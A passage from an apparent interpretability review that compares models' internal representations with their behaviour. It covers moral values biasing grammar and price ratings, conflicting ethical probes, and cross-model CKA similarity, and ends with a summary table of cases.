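Studies of value judgements test whether overlap inside a model predicts interference in its answers. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, wrote 17 sentences about actions ranging from very immoral to very moral. They made four versions of each with increasing numbers of grammatical errors, and another four that mentioned cheaper or more expensive objects in the background. The correlation between people's ratings of grammar and morality was only 0.05.

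In many open models, a sentence's moral content affected its grammar rating. Qwen2.5 7B gave a grammatical sentence about abandoning children a grammar rating of −3.77 on a scale from −10 to 10, while a sentence about funding clean water got 9.29. Bad grammar did not lower the models' moral ratings. The effect on grammar ratings remained when Cho and colleagues compared sentences that were equally predictable to the model, so it was not just a response to unusual text. Large closed models mostly showed no such effect.

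To inspect the models directly, Cho and colleagues computed a direction in the hidden states for each kind of value by subtracting the average activity for bad examples from the average for good ones. They measured where each test sentence fell along those directions. The table compares the models' price ratings with the overlap between the moral and economic directions at the layers Cho and colleagues highlighted.

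| Model | Price ratings and human moral ratings | Internal overlap, early layer | Internal overlap, middle layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.73 | 0.37 | −0.80 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.42 | 0.25 | −0.47 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.24 | 0.33 | −0.56 |

All three models have both internal overlap and biased ratings, but the amount of overlap does not predict how biased each model is. Mistral Small has more overlap than Gemma at both layers but less bias in its ratings. The sign of the overlap also depends on the layer, so someone who inspected only the middle layers might have expected immoral sentences to get higher price ratings. For grammar, ranking the models by overlap gives the same order as ranking them by bias, but three models are too few to draw a firm conclusion.

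Intervening on the models gives better evidence. Cho and colleagues reversed the moral component of the hidden states while the models rated grammar or price. At the best layer, the correlation between Qwen's price ratings and real prices rose from 0.20 to 0.55, so moral information was evidently interfering with the ratings. But the interference may come from how the model turns several kinds of "good" into a number, rather than from a faulty representation of price.

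### Conflicting ethical probes

Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026), in *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, asked whether internal conflict makes a model's moral choices less consistent. They trained separate probes on scenarios about deontology, which judges actions by rules, and utilitarianism, which judges them by consequences. Their conflict score is

C = |p_d − p_u| × min(c_d, c_u),

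where p_d and p_u are the two probes' predicted probabilities and c = 2|p − 0.5| is each probe's confidence. If the probes give 0.9 and 0.2, the score is 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. Two probes that disagree but are unsure get a lower score.

Models varied their choices more in scenarios with high conflict. The correlation was 0.36 for Mistral 7B, 0.29 for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.32 for Llama 3.3 70B, so conflict accounted for roughly 8% to 13% of the variation. These figures are probably too high for scenarios in general, because Xu and colleagues compared only the highest and lowest quarters of the conflict scores, and leaving out the middle tends to inflate correlations.

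Xu and colleagues' own follow-up tests weaken the result further. The probes often changed their predictions when a scenario was reworded without changing its meaning. Pushing hidden states along the probes' directions changed the model's preference for option A or B but did not make its ethical judgements more accurate. They also did not control for difficulty, which could make both the probes and the answers less consistent. The probes may have been responding to the style of each set of scenarios more than to the ethics in them.

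### Similar hidden states, different answers

*Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared hidden states across language models on 800 problems in science, mathematics, common sense and common misconceptions. It used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which is 1 when two models have the same pattern of similarities among problems and near 0 when the patterns are unrelated.

Across 14 models, the CKA similarity between models' hidden states averaged 0.897 on problems that most models got wrong and 0.830 on those that most got right. It was also higher for pairs of models that gave different answers than for pairs that agreed. Similar hidden states are therefore a poor predictor of whether two models will give the same answer. Some of the similarity does not come from learning, since untrained models averaged 0.864 and trained ones 0.612.

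The largest difference was between layers. CKA averaged 0.875 before the layer where a probe could first predict whether the model would be right, and 0.274 after it. Usama and Chang interpret this as models reading problems alike but reasoning about them differently. The drop could instead occur because later layers prepare the output and the models have different vocabularies. CKA also depends on the angles between hidden states, which outputs do not determine.

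Another of their tests removed the part of the hidden states that best predicted whether an answer would be correct. Only 1.5% of answers changed, or 5.5% with a larger set of problems. Usama and Chang conclude that the models share this information but hardly use it. However, a model could work out an answer without using any estimate of whether it will be right, so this result does not show that the models reason differently.

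Mathematics was an exception. On grade-school word problems, CKA was 0.89 for easy problems and 0.76 for hard ones. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic has few correct methods, so models that succeed at it end up with similar ones. That would fit the modular addition networks, but nobody traced the methods these language models used.

### Where the verdicts agree

| Case | Indirect sign | Internal finding | Agreement |
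|---|---|---|---|
| Othello, random games | Passes coherence tests | Accurate board, computed by many local rules | Yes for the board; rules not detected |
| Othello, championship games | Fails coherence tests | Less accurate board | Partial |
| Othello endgames | Moves remain legal | Moves often appear before the board | Possible second procedure not detected |
| Arithmetic in open models | Many correct answers | Overlapping heuristics | Method not detected |
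| Claude's addition | Describes the schoolbook method | Parallel paths for size and last digit | No |
| Clock and pizza | Different logit patterns and gradients | Two circuits, or one algorithm at a broader level | Disputed |
| Grokking | Fails new problems for a long time | General algorithm already growing | No, until late in training |
| Opposites in three languages | Correct in each | Largely shared features | Compatible, but correct answers prove little |
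| Moral value, grammar and price | Ratings depend on morality | Overlapping directions; changing one improves ratings | Mostly yes |
| Ethical frameworks | Inconsistent choices | Conflicting probes | Weak |
| Reasoning across models | Different answers | Similar early layers, different later ones | Unclear |

These cases cannot give a success rate for indirect tests. Researchers chose most of them because the task was easy to inspect or the behaviour was already puzzling. Some indirect signs in the table, such as correct answers, were also never meant as tests of internal organisation. To estimate the rate fairly, experimenters would need to choose a range of tasks and record an indirect verdict on each before anyone looked inside the model.
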